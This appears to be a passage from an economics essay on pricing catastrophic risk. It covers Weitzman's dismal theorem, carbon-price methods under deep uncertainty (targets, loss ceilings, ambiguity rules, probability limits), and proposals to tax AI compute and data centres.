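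With η = 2, that is the average of 1/C. Let C be 1 in the ordinary future, and suppose a catastrophe that cuts it to e^(−x) has a probability of 0.01/x³. A catastrophe that cuts C to 1% has a chance of about one in 10,000 and raises the price by 1%. One that cuts it to a millionth has a chance of one in 264,000 and makes the price almost five times as high. One that cuts it to a trillionth has a chance of one in 2.1 million and makes the price 474,000 times as high. The price goes to infinity as the assumed catastrophe gets worse.

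Weitzman called this "an absurd result", since no society would pay an infinite amount to avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide, and concluded that something must be wrong with the model. He suggested that the tail might not be exactly fat, the utility function might fail near zero, the worst catastrophes might lie ever further in the future, or expected utility might be the wrong tool. He still wanted economists to treat the theorem as a warning that tail outcomes could greatly raise the social cost of carbon. This conclusion is reasonable, but much weaker than the one many readers took from the 2009 paper.

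### Asteroids and other small risks

Nordhaus objected that people don't behave as the theorem implies. According to Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*, he calculated that on Weitzman's assumptions the world would pay $10 trillion to remove a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike. That payment implies a loss of a trillion trillion dollars, or ten billion years of output for a world that produces $100 trillion a year. Spending on finding and tracking dangerous asteroids was actually perhaps $4 million a year. Nordhaus added that anyone who accepted the theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety", because biotechnology, nuclear weapons, robots and much else also carry some unknown chance of disaster.

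The spending figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because tracking asteroids is cheap and a small budget may buy most of the protection available. Governments can also neglect a risk by mistake. But the possibility that everyone is mistaken is not enough to support a theory that values civilisation at ten billion years of output.

Weitzman replies in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that each of the other half-dozen or so serious risks deserves its own rough calculation, and that their existence is no reason to ignore climate change. He had already argued that asteroids are a poor comparison. Astronomers know a good deal about orbits and past collisions, so the probability is small and fairly well known, whereas nobody has observed a planet take in this much greenhouse gas this quickly. This explains why climate change might be worse than asteroids, but it doesn't justify the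 ten billion years. He conceded that people wouldn't pay an infinite amount to remove the tail and that something must thin it, and insisted only that the answer would depend on how it is thinned.

Nordhaus and Weitzman also disagreed about whether people would learn of a coming catastrophe early enough to prevent it. In Nordhaus's DICE model, catastrophe meant consumption per person falling to half of today's level or less. It happened only when climate sensitivity was 10 degrees, damage rose abruptly at 3 degrees of warming and nobody acted. Even then, people had 80 years to end emissions. Weitzman replied that about 35% of any extra carbon dioxide is still in the air after a century and about 20% after a thousand years, so a warning could come too late to help much. He conceded that nobody had modelled the question properly.

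Weitzman also argued that when experts disagree about whether the tail is fat or thin, and a policymaker finds both views equally likely, policy should lean towards the fat-tailed advice. A homeowner does much the same in buying fire insurance when one adviser says it is needed and another says it isn't. This is sound if the fat-tailed loss is large but finite. If it were infinite, the even odds would be irrelevant, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of a fat tail would make the expected loss infinite and justify the same policy. Weitzman noted that nuclear power and geoengineering, two possible remedies for warming, have bad tails of their own. Giving them the same small chance of an infinite loss makes the expected loss infinite on both sides of the comparison.

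### Can anything limit the damage?

Several critics tried to remove the infinity by showing that the worst outcomes are impossible. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorts through their arguments. He has some sympathy for doubts about where the fat tail comes from. Weitzman's starting belief, with its weight of 1/s^k, is one way to represent ignorance, but another standard rule makes large values of s exponentially unlikely. (In the bell-curve example even that would not be enough. The value of a sure future unit there grows as e^(2s²), which outruns any exponential decline, so a person would need a starting belief that falls faster still, or one with a ceiling.)

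Costello and co-authors (2010) put an upper limit on temperature and found that the infinity disappears. Millner offers a physical reason for such a limit. The higher the climate sensitivity, the longer the climate takes to warm fully. In a simple model, warming t years after carbon dioxide doubles is

T = S × (1 − e^(−K√t/S))

where S is the sensitivity and K is a constant. However large S is, T can never exceed K√t. Suppose that ceiling is 10 degrees after a century. A sensitivity of 3 degrees would have produced 2.9 degrees of warming by then, a sensitivity of 10 would have produced 6.3, and a sensitivity of 100 only 9.5.

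Millner nevertheless thinks this argument fails, because it depends on how the critics model damage. In their formulas, people always have something left to consume, even at temperatures that would boil blood. If consumption reaches zero at some finite temperature, and there is any chance of reaching it, the expected loss is infinite again for any η of 1 or more. The ceiling on warming also rises with time, and in the example it would reach 20 degrees after four centuries.

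How fat the tail has to be depends on two other numbers. Suppose that the probability density of a very high temperature T falls as 1/T^g and that consumption falls as 1/T^γ. With relative risk aversion η, the loss of welfare grows as T^(γ(η−1)), and its average is finite only if

g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

A well-known model of climate feedbacks gives g = 2, and the damage function in DICE has γ = 2. The expected loss is then finite only if η is below 1.5. At η = 2, which many economists have used, the loss has the same tail as the bottom row of the first table. With Weitzman's steeper damage function, where γ is about 6.7, η would have to be below 1.15. These calculations assume the warming arrives all at once, so they overstate the problem for anyone who discounts the distant future. Even so, common assumptions can produce an infinite expected loss without unusual risk aversion.

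### Can anything limit how bad it is?

Even if consumption can fall to zero, the loss is infinite only because the usual utility function treats zero consumption as infinitely bad. Millner considers this assumption the weakest part of the theorem. Economists adopted that function for convenience, and expected utility theory doesn't require it. Millner proposes a function from finance in which an extra unit is worth 1/(ν + c/η)^η to somebody who consumes c. The added constant ν keeps that value finite when c is zero.

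With η = 4 and a very fat-tailed forecast of growth, Millner found that the price of a sure future unit was about 100 million times higher at ν = 0.001 than at ν = 1. Above ν = 1, the choice of ν hardly affected the price. He suggests that values in that range might suit fat-tailed risks, since the tail no longer determines the price.

The drawback of that stability is that, at ν = 1, an extra dollar is worth only 2.4 times as much to a person with nothing at all as to a person with today's average consumption. Many people would think that far too low. The ratio rises to 150 at ν = 0.1 and to about four billion at ν = 0.001. But anyone who picks a much smaller ν gets a finite price that again depends heavily on the ν chosen, as Weitzman had predicted.

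Millner's second defence of bounded utility uses a theorem by Graciela Chichilnisky. It implies that when utility has a lower limit, an outcome with a small enough probability cannot change which of two policies is better. But if the limit is very low, that probability may have to be very small. Weitzman's floor also limits utility, and with λ at 1,000, a 0.5% risk was still worth 83% of consumption.

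Society's welfare can also be unbounded even if each person's is bounded. In an example of Millner's, people differ in a number φ that measures how much they fear low consumption, and a person's utility is −1/(v + c)^φ, where c is consumption relative to today's level. This has a lower limit for everyone if v is above zero. Let v be 0.1, and suppose the number of people with a given φ falls as e^(−φ), so very fearful people are rare. When consumption falls below about 27% of today's level, disutility grows with φ faster than the number of people shrinks, and total disutility is infinite. A vanishingly small group of very fearful people then determines the total for the whole society. This could be a reason to take their fears seriously or a reason not to add up welfare in this way. The second seems more persuasive when the most fearful people in the sum are too rare to exist in any real population.

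A catastrophe that left no consumption would also leave nobody alive, which Weitzman's formula does not account for. It uses the average utility of the people alive, which goes to minus infinity as their consumption approaches zero. Millner prefers a rule from population ethics that multiplies the number of people by how far their average utility exceeds a fixed level. Under that rule an empty world scores zero, so the loss from extinction is the value of the lives that people would otherwise have lived. That loss may be enormous, but it is finite if the number of lives is finite.

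### Testing the models for fat tails

*Testing the Dismal Theorem* (2021) checked whether the models that governments use produce fat tails. Anthoff and Tol ran DICE, FUND and PAGE 100,000 times each with different parameter values, and measured how quickly the highest estimates of the social cost of carbon became rarer as they increased. Their tail index corresponds to a in the first table, so an index below 1 means the average doesn't exist. The results below come from one standard estimator, with a relative risk aversion of 1.

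| Model | Pure rate of time preference 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 6.6 | 9.0 | 17.1 |
| PAGE | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| FUND | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.5 |

DICE and PAGE have finite averages at every discount rate, but FUND has one only if the modeller discounts heavily. At a tail index of 0.6, ten times as many runs would typically give an average about four times as high, so any published average would depend partly on the number of runs. The fixed rates of 2.5%, 3% and 5% that US agencies used mostly keep FUND's index above 1, where the average is finite, though only just at 2.5%.

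Anthoff and Tol trace the difference to how each model handles damage. In DICE, damage is a percentage of consumption, so some consumption always remains. In FUND, damage is an amount subtracted from consumption, so it can take everything. PAGE also subtracts an amount, but it draws its uncertain parameters from ranges with fixed ends. Its thin tail therefore partly reflects limits that the modellers imposed, which makes the test better evidence about the models than about the climate.

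They also tested 2,786 published estimates from 148 papers. The index was about 1.2, with a standard error of 0.3, which is too imprecise to show whether the average exists. In the working paper, they write in the introduction that the theorem "stands", in the abstract only that the published estimates cannot reject it, and in the conclusion that the evidence is mixed. The abstract of the published version, *Testing the dismal theorem* (2022), reports "qualified support" from the published estimates. That may slightly overstate the result, since failing to rule out an infinite average is not evidence for one. The spread of published estimates also reflects economists' disagreements about discounting and method, so it isn't a probability distribution for the harm itself.

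### What the first payment is worth, and the last

John Horowitz and Andreas Lange, and separately Larry Karp, accepted Weitzman's mathematics but argued that he had calculated the wrong quantity. In Millner's account of their reasoning, an infinite value for the first small sacrifice means that people should make some sacrifice, but doesn't determine how large it should be.

Suppose people consume 1 today and will consume 1 in future, except that there is a one-in-10,000 chance that they will have nothing. With η = 2, the first crumb they set aside for that future is worth infinitely much. After they have set aside an amount a, setting aside a little more costs 1/(1 − a)² per unit and brings an expected benefit of

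0.9999/(1 + a)² + 0.0001/a²

A further sure unit in the future is worth exactly one unit today when a, the amount people set aside, is about 2.9% of consumption. If the chance of ruin is one in a million, the figure is 0.6%. Once people have set that much aside, they have something even in the worst future and no reason to set aside more.

A Pigouvian price is set at the best level of the activity, where it can be quite ordinary even if the same calculation on the world's current path gives an infinite figure.

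Millner replies that people can't save anything for the future with certainty, because cutting emissions changes the odds of a catastrophe without guaranteeing anyone a minimum to live on. In his version, more abatement thins the tail of the temperature distribution, which raises g. If an affordable amount of abatement raises g above 1 + γ(η − 1), the best amount to spend is finite, though it may be large. If no affordable amount does, expected welfare is minus infinity whatever people do. Millner thinks this case can't be ruled out, but it wouldn't really support any particular carbon price, since every price would lead to the same infinite loss.

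### Total loss, marginal damage and the tax

People arguing about infinite prices often confuse the expected total loss, the expected marginal damage and the tax needed to bring about the best level of the activity, even though these can differ enormously.

In the earlier example of the smoky factory, the q-th tonne earns 120 − q dollars and does q/2 dollars of harm. If the town also faced an asteroid risk with an infinite expected loss, its expected total loss would be infinite. But the factory has no effect on asteroids, so the marginal damage at the best output, and therefore the tax, would still be $40.

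Marginal damage can be finite even when the activity makes the disaster worse. Suppose the disaster does X dollars of damage, where X follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1 and a tail exponent of 1, so its average is infinite. If one more tonne adds √X dollars to the damage, the added harm has a tail exponent of 2 and an average of $2. The extra tonne does more harm in the worst futures, but not in proportion to the disaster. Expected marginal damage would be infinite if the tonne added a fixed percentage of X, or if it slightly raised the probability of a disaster with an infinite expected loss. People who think each large AI training run adds to the chance of a catastrophe with unlimited damage are assuming the latter. An infinite expected total therefore doesn't determine the price, which depends on how one more unit changes the tail.

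Marginal value can also be infinite when the total loss is finite. If the utility of consuming c is √c, losing everything is a finite loss, but marginal utility is infinite at zero consumption.

Suppose the marginal damage from the factory is infinite at every level of output. The best output is then zero. The first tonne would earn the factory $120, so a tax of $120 per tonne is enough to stop production, and a tax of $1 million or $1 trillion would do the same. $120 is the choke price, the lowest price at which nobody buys any of the activity, and it depends only on what the activity is worth to the people doing it. Once a regulator is confident that even the first tonne does more than $120 of harm, the best policy is the same whether that harm is $200, $2 million or infinite.

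A finite tax is also enough if only high output is dangerous. Suppose each tonne above 50 adds to the chance of an unbounded loss, while the first 50 do only the usual harm from smoke. The best output is then 50 tonnes. Marginal damage is $25 just below 50 tonnes and infinite just above, and a tax of 120 − 50 = $70 stops the factory there. The regulator needs to know the factory's profits to calculate this tax, and a tax even slightly too low would let output pass 50, so a cap of 50 tonnes would be safer.

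If the alarm is false, closing the factory makes society lose the $4,800 a week it gains under the ordinary $40 tax. An infinite damage estimate makes it impossible to weigh that loss against the chance that the estimate is wrong.

The choke price works as a ceiling only if the harm stops when the activity does. A tax high enough to end all carbon emissions would leave the existing carbon dioxide in the air, and if the harm from each tonne were infinite, people ought to keep paying to remove it until they had nothing left to spend. Stopping can also be dangerous. If the world gave up fossil fuels overnight, it would lose much of its fertiliser and most of the transport that brings food to cities, and in some resulting futures people would have almost nothing to live on. The utility function that makes a climate catastrophe infinitely bad also makes those futures infinitely bad, so it cannot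 rank an overnight ban on fossil fuels against continued emissions.

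## How can a price be set when the expected damage cannot be calculated?

A regulator may be unable to calculate expected damage because nobody can put trustworthy probabilities on the possible harms, or because the average harm is infinite. Economists have proposed setting the price instead by choosing a target for the activity, capping the loss that enters the calculation, using decision rules designed for unknown probabilities, or limiting the chance of disaster. Each method requires somebody to choose a number that is hard to pin down, and the price can depend heavily on that choice.

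### Choosing the target first

Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, thought that Pigou was right to tax pollution but that nobody knew how high the tax should be. They proposed that a government choose a standard, such as a minimum level of oxygen in a river, and charge every polluter the same tax per unit of waste. If the river falls short of the standard, the government raises the tax. It has to measure the oxygen but doesn't have to measure the damage. The result is a target-consistent price, the price expected to achieve a chosen target at least cost.

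A tax meets the target at the lowest cost because every firm cuts its waste until avoiding the next unit would cost more than the tax. Suppose the cost of cutting another tonne starts at zero and rises steadily, by $1 per tonne cut at factory A and $10 at factory B, and the government wants a total cut of 110 tonnes. If it orders each factory to cut 55 tonnes, they spend about $16,600 in total. With a tax of $100 per tonne, A cuts 100 tonnes and B cuts 10, at a total cost of $5,500. Baumol and Oates proved that a tax also minimizes the cost when firms pursue growth or sales instead of profit, provided they keep their costs down. They cited one study of water quality in which a uniform tax would have cost about half as much as direct controls.

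Baumol and Oates admitted that the standards would be "somewhat arbitrary", and advised governments to use them sparingly. The method is safest when an activity clearly does great harm and reducing it is fairly cheap. A government can then be confident that a large cut will make people better off, even without knowing exactly how large the cut should be. They thought it would be "perverse perfectionism" to reject the method in such cases because it falls short of the ideal.

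### Target-consistent carbon prices

Britain once based its official carbon values on the damage estimates in the Stern Review. The UK government's *Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal* (2009) based them instead on the cost of meeting the country's emissions targets. The business and energy department, BEIS, kept this method in its 2021 review, *Valuation of greenhouse gas emissions*, which gave a central value of £280 for a tonne emitted in 2030. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025) explains that Britain still uses this approach partly because damage estimates are so uncertain.

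France calls its figure the value of climate action. In 2008 the government set it at €100 a tonne for 2030. *La valeur de l'action pour le climat* (2019), a report from the government's planning institute, France Stratégie, raised the 2030 value to €250 because the targets and the available technology had changed and France had fallen behind on its emission cuts. France Stratégie (2025) raised the starting value, for 2025, by 37%, from €187 to €256, because the draft national strategy called for emissions in 2030 to be 50% below their 1990 level instead of 40%. The new values for 2030 and 2050 are €300 and €563.

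From 2025 the French value rises at the official discount rate of 3.2% a year. OFCE (2025), a Paris research institute, explains that avoiding a tonne then has the same present value whenever it happens, which keeps down the total cost of the transition. In *1 tonne de CO2 évitée*, de la Brosse (2026) notes that the value would fall if green technology became cheaper and rise if the target became stricter. The economist Christian Gollier reached similar numbers from a global target. According to Getlink's *Note de synthèse 5ème rencontre du climat* (2026), he started from the 900 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide the world could still emit while keeping warming to 2 degrees, and estimated a price of €250 today.

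The High-Level Commission on Carbon Prices (2017), led by Stern and Joseph Stiglitz, looked for carbon prices consistent with the Paris Agreement, which aims to keep warming well below 2 degrees. It used technology forecasts, national plans and global models, and did not estimate climate damage. It recommended at least $40 to $80 a tonne by 2020 and $50 to $100 by 2030, with lower prices possible in poorer countries.

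Kaufman, Barron and colleagues (2020), in *A near-term to net zero alternative to the social cost of carbon*, calculate carbon prices only for the next ten years, because prices that depend on technology decades from now are very uncertain. A government chooses a year for reaching net-zero emissions and a path to it, then uses an energy model to find the near-term price that would keep emissions on that path. It repeats the exercise as conditions change. For the United States, with a straight path to net zero in 2050, they estimated prices of $34 to $64 a tonne in 2025 and $77 to $124 in 2030. Their summary, *Net Zero Carbon Prices*, gives a central 2025 price of $52, which falls to $32 with a 2060 target and rises to $93 with a 2040 target.

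| Price set by | Target | Price per tonne in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| High-Level Commission on Carbon Prices | Paris Agreement | $50 to $100 or more |
| Kaufman and colleagues | US net zero by 2050 | $77 to $124 |
| UK government | UK emissions targets | £280 |
| France Stratégie | French emissions targets | €300 |

The commission and Kaufman and colleagues get lower prices partly because they assume that efficiency standards, subsidies and other policies will also cut emissions. The European figures are meant for judging public projects and policies of every kind. France Stratégie's *The new trajectory for the value of climate action* (2025) warns against treating its value as a recommended tax rate.

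### Is a damage estimate hidden in the target?

A government that requires a cut costing €300 for the last tonne, solely to avoid climate damage, is acting as if that tonne does at least €300 of harm. Because this damage estimate is implicit, nobody has to defend it. Boyce (2017), in *The humble economist*, compares two prices from Nordhaus's DICE model that show how far an implicit estimate can differ from an explicit one. The price that best balanced costs and benefits was $37 in 2020 and allowed 3.5 degrees of warming by 2100. Limiting warming to 2.5 degrees required a price of $229. Anyone who supports the 2.5-degree limit purely because its benefits exceed its costs must think a tonne does about six times as much harm as it does in DICE.

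Boyce prefers the stricter limit, but for a different reason. He thinks climate policy should aim at safety, as much environmental law does. The US Clean Air Act, for example, requires the EPA to set air quality standards that protect public health, without weighing the cost of cleaner air. In his view, scientists and the public should choose the goal, and economists should find the cheapest way to reach it. In *A Social Cost of Carbon Consistent with a Net-Zero Climate Goal*, Stern, Stiglitz and colleagues similarly take the Paris Agreement and President Biden's net-zero commitment as given.

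Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues (2021) objected that a price set to meet an emissions target depends on politics. The first Trump administration had no target, so a price set this way would have been zero. They also showed that the calculation can contain hidden, convenient assumptions. Britain, for example, had lowered its price by assuming that it could buy emission cuts from other countries after 2030. They doubted that switching to a target removes the uncertainty, because published estimates of the price needed in 2030 to keep warming to 1.5 degrees ranged from $135 to more than $5,000 a tonne.

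Their argument about politics looks weaker now. In 2021 they thought an open scientific process would make a damage-based figure hard for a later administration to undermine, but in 2025 the White House simply told agencies to stop using one. Their point about uncertainty applies mainly to distant or very strict targets. Kaufman and colleagues' range for 2025 is much narrower, though partly because they had already chosen the target year and the path.

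A known physical threshold can justify a target or a cap without a precise damage estimate. Nobody knows where the threshold lies for the climate as a whole, and Boyce accepts that any line between safe and dangerous warming is partly arbitrary. Public agreement on a target gives a government a good reason to keep its promise, but doesn't show that the target is right.

A target still requires less knowledge than a Pigouvian price, because its supporters only have to show that the last tonne avoided would have done more harm than it cost to avoid. The commission's range for 2030 meets this condition because it is below the EPA's central estimate of $230 for that year. France's €300 is above that estimate, so its supporters need another argument, such as the catastrophes that the EPA left out or the value of keeping an international promise.

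A fixed target can also become outdated. If the climate turns out to be more sensitive than expected, staying below 2 degrees will cost more but bring the same benefit. Conte and Kelly cite a study by Fitzpatrick and Kelly in which the best temperature target rises in that case, and keeping the 2-degree target makes people worse off. Baumol and Oates suggested revising standards as their cost became known, which would bring the method closer to Pigou's.

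### Putting a ceiling on the loss

Weitzman made the infinite loss in his model finite by putting a value on the survival of civilisation. One way to estimate that value is to multiply the value of a statistical life by the number of people. At $10 million per life, the total for eight billion people is $80 quadrillion, or 800 years of world output.

Suppose the world emits 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the next decade, and this adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that civilisation collapses. If we ignore discounting and every other harm, the price per tonne is the value of civilisation times 0.001, divided by 400 billion.

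| What the ceiling counts | Value of civilisation | Price per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years of world output | $3 quadrillion | $7.50 |
| Everyone alive today, at $10 million each | $80 quadrillion | $200 |
| A hundred times as many people, to include later generations | $8,000 quadrillion | $20,000 |

The climate risk is the same in every row. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, calls the choice of ceiling a major challenge for this method. He questions whether economists may infer the value of a statistical life from people's behaviour, and whether a civilisation is worth only the sum of the lives in it. An economist who picks one of these ceilings largely decides the price, though neither scientists nor the public have settled which ceiling is right.

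Frank nevertheless thinks economists should use a ceiling and include the worst outcomes. He argues that advisers have a duty to be honest about uncertainty and to consider what happens if they are wrong. In his view, a carbon price that is too high does manageable damage, while one that is too low may contribute to a catastrophe. He concedes that his argument is weakest where this caution conflicts with scientific accuracy. Advisers can at least publish the price under several ceilings and let an elected government choose.

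Economists have also capped the loss without valuing civilisation directly. In 2011 Simon Dietz ran the PAGE model assuming that climate change could never destroy more than 99% of consumption. With a pure rate of time preference of 0.1% and a relative risk aversion of 1, he got an average price of $445 a tonne, with 90% of the results between $21 and $1,862. The US government had earlier estimated about $43 with the same model, but it used a higher discount rate.

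The choice of ceiling on damages sometimes makes no difference to the best policy. Conte and Kelly describe work by Newbold and Daigneault, who limited damages by setting a minimum level of consumption. With a minimum of 0.5% of today's level, people would pay 10% of consumption every year to prevent all warming, and with a minimum of 0.00001% they would pay 99%. Eliminating carbon emissions would cost only about 7.4% of world output in DICE, and Conte and Kelly point out that once people would pay more than that, the best policy is zero emissions whatever the minimum. The ceiling still matters if it brings willingness to pay below the cost of eliminating emissions. Costello and colleagues, who capped the temperature at between 20 and 50 degrees and assumed milder damage, found a willingness to pay of only 3 to 5%.

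### When the probabilities are unknown

A ceiling doesn't help a regulator who has several models of the damage but no sound basis for judging how likely each is to be right. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for such cases in 1989. The regulator lists every set of probabilities that seems credible, calculates the expected result of each policy under each set, and chooses the policy whose worst expected result is best.

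Suppose the q-th unit of an activity is worth 120 − q dollars to the people doing it, as in the smoky factory. Three damage models put the expected harm from each unit at $20, $40 and $90, regardless of the number of units. If the regulator gives the models equal probability, the price is the expected marginal damage, $50. If the regulator is willing to consider putting all the probability on any one model, Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule sets the price at $90, the expected harm in the most severe model. A regulator who finds that too extreme could give half the weight to the equal probabilities and half to the most severe model, which makes the price $70.

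| Rule | Price | Units | Net gain if harm is $20 | If $40 | If $90 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $50 | 70 | $4,550 | $3,150 | −$350 | $2,450 |
| Half and half | $70 | 50 | $3,750 | $2,750 | $250 | $2,250 |
| Worst case | $90 | 30 | $2,550 | $1,950 | $450 | $1,650 |

The worst-case price guarantees a gain of at least $450 but reduces the average gain by $800. The mixture avoids a loss in every model and reduces the average gain by only $200. It is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule applied only to the sets of probabilities that give each model at least a one-in-six chance.

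The weights can also depend on how much is at stake. Under smooth ambiguity aversion, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji introduced in 2005, the regulator first calculates the expected gain under each model. The regulator then treats the differences between models as a risk of their own, with a separate degree of aversion to it. Robust control, which Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought into economics from engineering, starts with a preferred set of probabilities and imagines an opponent who shifts them towards worse outcomes but pays a penalty for each shift. With equal starting probabilities, the weight on each model in this example is proportional to

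e^(damage/ξ)

where damage is the total harm under that model and ξ is the size of the penalty in dollars. (Smooth ambiguity aversion gives the same weights if the aversion takes an exponential form.) If ξ is $3,000, each extra $3,000 of damage multiplies a model's weight by about 2.7. The weights come to 17%, 24% and 59%, and the price is about $66. It falls to $56 if ξ is $10,000 and rises to $81 if ξ is $1,000. Hansen and Sargent suggest choosing ξ so that the shifted probabilities would be hard to tell from the original ones using the available data. That ties the caution to the evidence, but the regulator still has to decide how hard is hard enough.

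Barnett, Brock and Hansen (2020) applied these ideas to carbon in *Pricing Uncertainty Induced by Climate Change*. They distinguished between ordinary risk within each model, doubt about how to weight the models, and the possibility that every model is wrong in some way. Their social cost of carbon is still an expected marginal damage, but it gives more probability to the models in which emissions make people worst off. This produces a single price that a government could charge, with the extra amount for doubt shown separately.

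All these rules depend on which models the regulator includes. If somebody adds a fourth model in which each unit does $150 of harm, the worst-case rule shuts the activity down, because even the first unit is worth only $120. A regulator who used expected value and gave the new model a 1% chance would raise the price from $50 to $51. The worst-case rule therefore gives a lot of influence to whoever decides which models are credible.

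These rules also don't handle infinite expected damage. If one credible model has an infinite expected loss, the worst-case rule and the half-and-half mixture both give an infinite result. Robust control can produce an infinite weighted loss even when the ordinary average is finite. This happens if the regulator also applies the exponential weights to outcomes within a model, because the weights grow faster than the probabilities in a fat tail shrink. A regulator who faces both problems has to limit the damage before using these rules.

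### Limiting the chance of disaster

A government can set a price without valuing the disaster if it chooses the highest probability of disaster it will accept. It then finds the cheapest policy that keeps the probability within that limit and charges the price that brings the policy about. Baumol and Oates proposed a limit of this kind when they suggested that noise should stay below a set level at least 99% of the time.

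Wagner and Weitzman's 2015 estimates, which Frank reproduces, show how this might work for the climate. They give the chance of more than 6 degrees of warming at different concentrations of greenhouse gases, measured in parts per million of carbon dioxide or its equivalent.

| Concentration | 500 | 550 | 600 | 650 | 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of more than 6 degrees | 1.2% | 3% | 5% | 8% | 11% |

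A government that would accept a 5% chance should keep the concentration below 600, and one that would accept only 3% should keep it below 550. An energy model can then find the price. (Like Weitzman's 2009 figures, these probabilities now look too high.)

A price can be set to keep the chance of 6 degrees of warming below a limit such as 5%, even if the damage from that warming is infinite or impossible to value. This requires a reliable probability for the event people know least about. A regulator with several climate models could require the chance to stay below 5% in each of them, but would still have to decide which models to include.

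Choosing a limit also implies a value for avoiding the disaster. Suppose staying below 550 instead of 600 would cost the world an extra $10 trillion. The stricter limit lowers the chance of disaster by two percentage points, so a government that chooses it for that reason alone values avoiding the disaster at no less than $500 trillion. The government should at least work out this figure before settling on an acceptable chance of disaster, because a small change in the limit can be very expensive.

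A probability limit doesn't account for how bad the disaster would be, so 7 degrees of warming counts the same as 15. The limit can also become impossible to meet. If new research showed that the chance of disaster was already 6% without any further emissions, a 5% limit would give the government no guidance, although cutting emissions would still reduce the danger. The government would then have to make the chance as low as it could at a cost it was willing to bear, so it would still have to weigh the disaster against other uses of the money.

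### Several catastrophes at once

These methods set a price for one danger at a time. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck argue that this can go wrong when several dangers are large, such as climate change, pandemics, nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism. People have to pay for protection against all of them out of the same income, so preventing all of them may not be worth the cost even if preventing any one alone would be.

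Suppose there are three unrelated possible catastrophes, each of which would permanently reduce consumption. People would give up 40% of their consumption to remove any one of them while the other two remained, and removing each costs 25%. In Martin and Pindyck's model with a relative risk aversion of 2, removing one is as good as multiplying consumption by 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67. Removing each further catastrophe adds another 0.67 to that multiplier, but each payment takes 25% of the remaining consumption.

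| Catastrophes removed | Share of consumption left after paying | Multiplier from greater safety | Equivalent consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 75% | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 56% | 2.33 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 42% | 3.00 | 1.27 |

The best choice is to remove two of the three threats and live with the third. Once two are gone, people would pay only 22% of their remaining consumption to remove the last one, less than the 25% that removing it costs. The amounts people would pay to remove each threat on its own add up to 120% of consumption, more than anyone could pay. They would give up 67% to remove all three.

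Each unresolved catastrophe also makes preventing the others more valuable, because it makes people more likely to be poor in future. If the risks are small, both effects are negligible and a government can price each risk separately. If the risks threaten a substantial share of consumption, a carbon price calculated in isolation could be too high or too low, depending on which other dangers the calculation leaves out and what the government does about them. In Martin and Pindyck's model, people either prevent a catastrophe or accept it, but a carbon price also has to work for partial cuts in emissions. Conte and Kelly say economists have yet to work out the best policy for an economy with many fat-tailed risks.

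## What would a tax on AI training compute be charged on, and for which harms?

Since 2023, people have proposed taxing AI to raise revenue, slow the automation of jobs, make data centres pay for the burden they put on the power grid, and reduce the risk of catastrophe. Several of these proposals are called a "compute tax", but few would charge for training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A tax on training compute makes most sense as a response to catastrophic risk, though even there the amount of compute is a rough guide to the harm and becomes less accurate every year.

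### Four reasons to tax AI

About three quarters of US federal revenue comes from labour, which AI may replace. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) would make up the lost revenue by taxing the AI services that consumers buy and exempting businesses. They oppose a tax on computation, which they compare to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". (Korinek has an unpaid advisory role at the AI company Anthropic, which had no say in the analysis.) Their *Public Finance in the Age of AI* reserves compute taxes for a much later economy, in which AI systems produce most of the value and reinvest it without people consuming it.

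Other proposals would raise revenue by taxing data centres. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) lists a draft by Senator Ron Wyden to tax their gross revenue at a rate still to be decided, and a plan by Senator Ruben Gallego to tax it at 10%. None of these taxes is Pigouvian, because a company's sales don't measure the harm it does to outsiders.

Andrew Yang, a former Democratic presidential candidate, wants a compute tax to protect jobs and to make the largest AI companies pay more, according to World Journal's *從另類變主流 算力課稅將成美國選戰新訴求*, a Chinese-language summary of a Wall Street Journal article. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, supports the tax as a way to slow automation. He thinks it would give companies less reason to replace tens of thousands of employees with a data centre.

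A tax meant to slow automation probably doesn't price an externality. A translator who loses work to cheaper software suffers a real loss, but the translator's customers gain from the lower price, and economists don't usually treat such shifts of income as external harm. One argument for an exception, made by Falk and Tsoukalas and cited in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), is that dismissed workers spend less and the company dismissing them ignores the sales other companies lose. Even if that is right, the tax should be charged on the dismissals or the automation, because a model that replaces nobody can take as much computation to train as one that replaces thousands of people.

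It is also unclear whether AI will mostly replace workers or make them more productive. Jonathan Choi and Paul Connell extended a standard model of automation to cover both possibilities and concluded that any fixed policy is "unacceptably fragile" (abstract reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Choi & Connell*, 2026).

Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to address rising power bills by charging data centres an excise tax that increases with their energy use, Jacobs reports in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*. In Ohio, Faivre and Cen write, the utility AEP told residential customers to expect bills to go up by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. If a utility builds power lines for a data centre that then uses less electricity than planned, other customers may have to cover the difference. Ohio now makes large data centres pay for at least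 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, whether they use it or not.

Warren's tax is Pigouvian to the extent that it charges for costs like these, and electricity or reserved grid capacity is the right thing to tax. A tax per FLOP would give a data centre no reason to buy chips that need less power, just as a tax on a factory's output gives it no reason to produce less smoke per unit.

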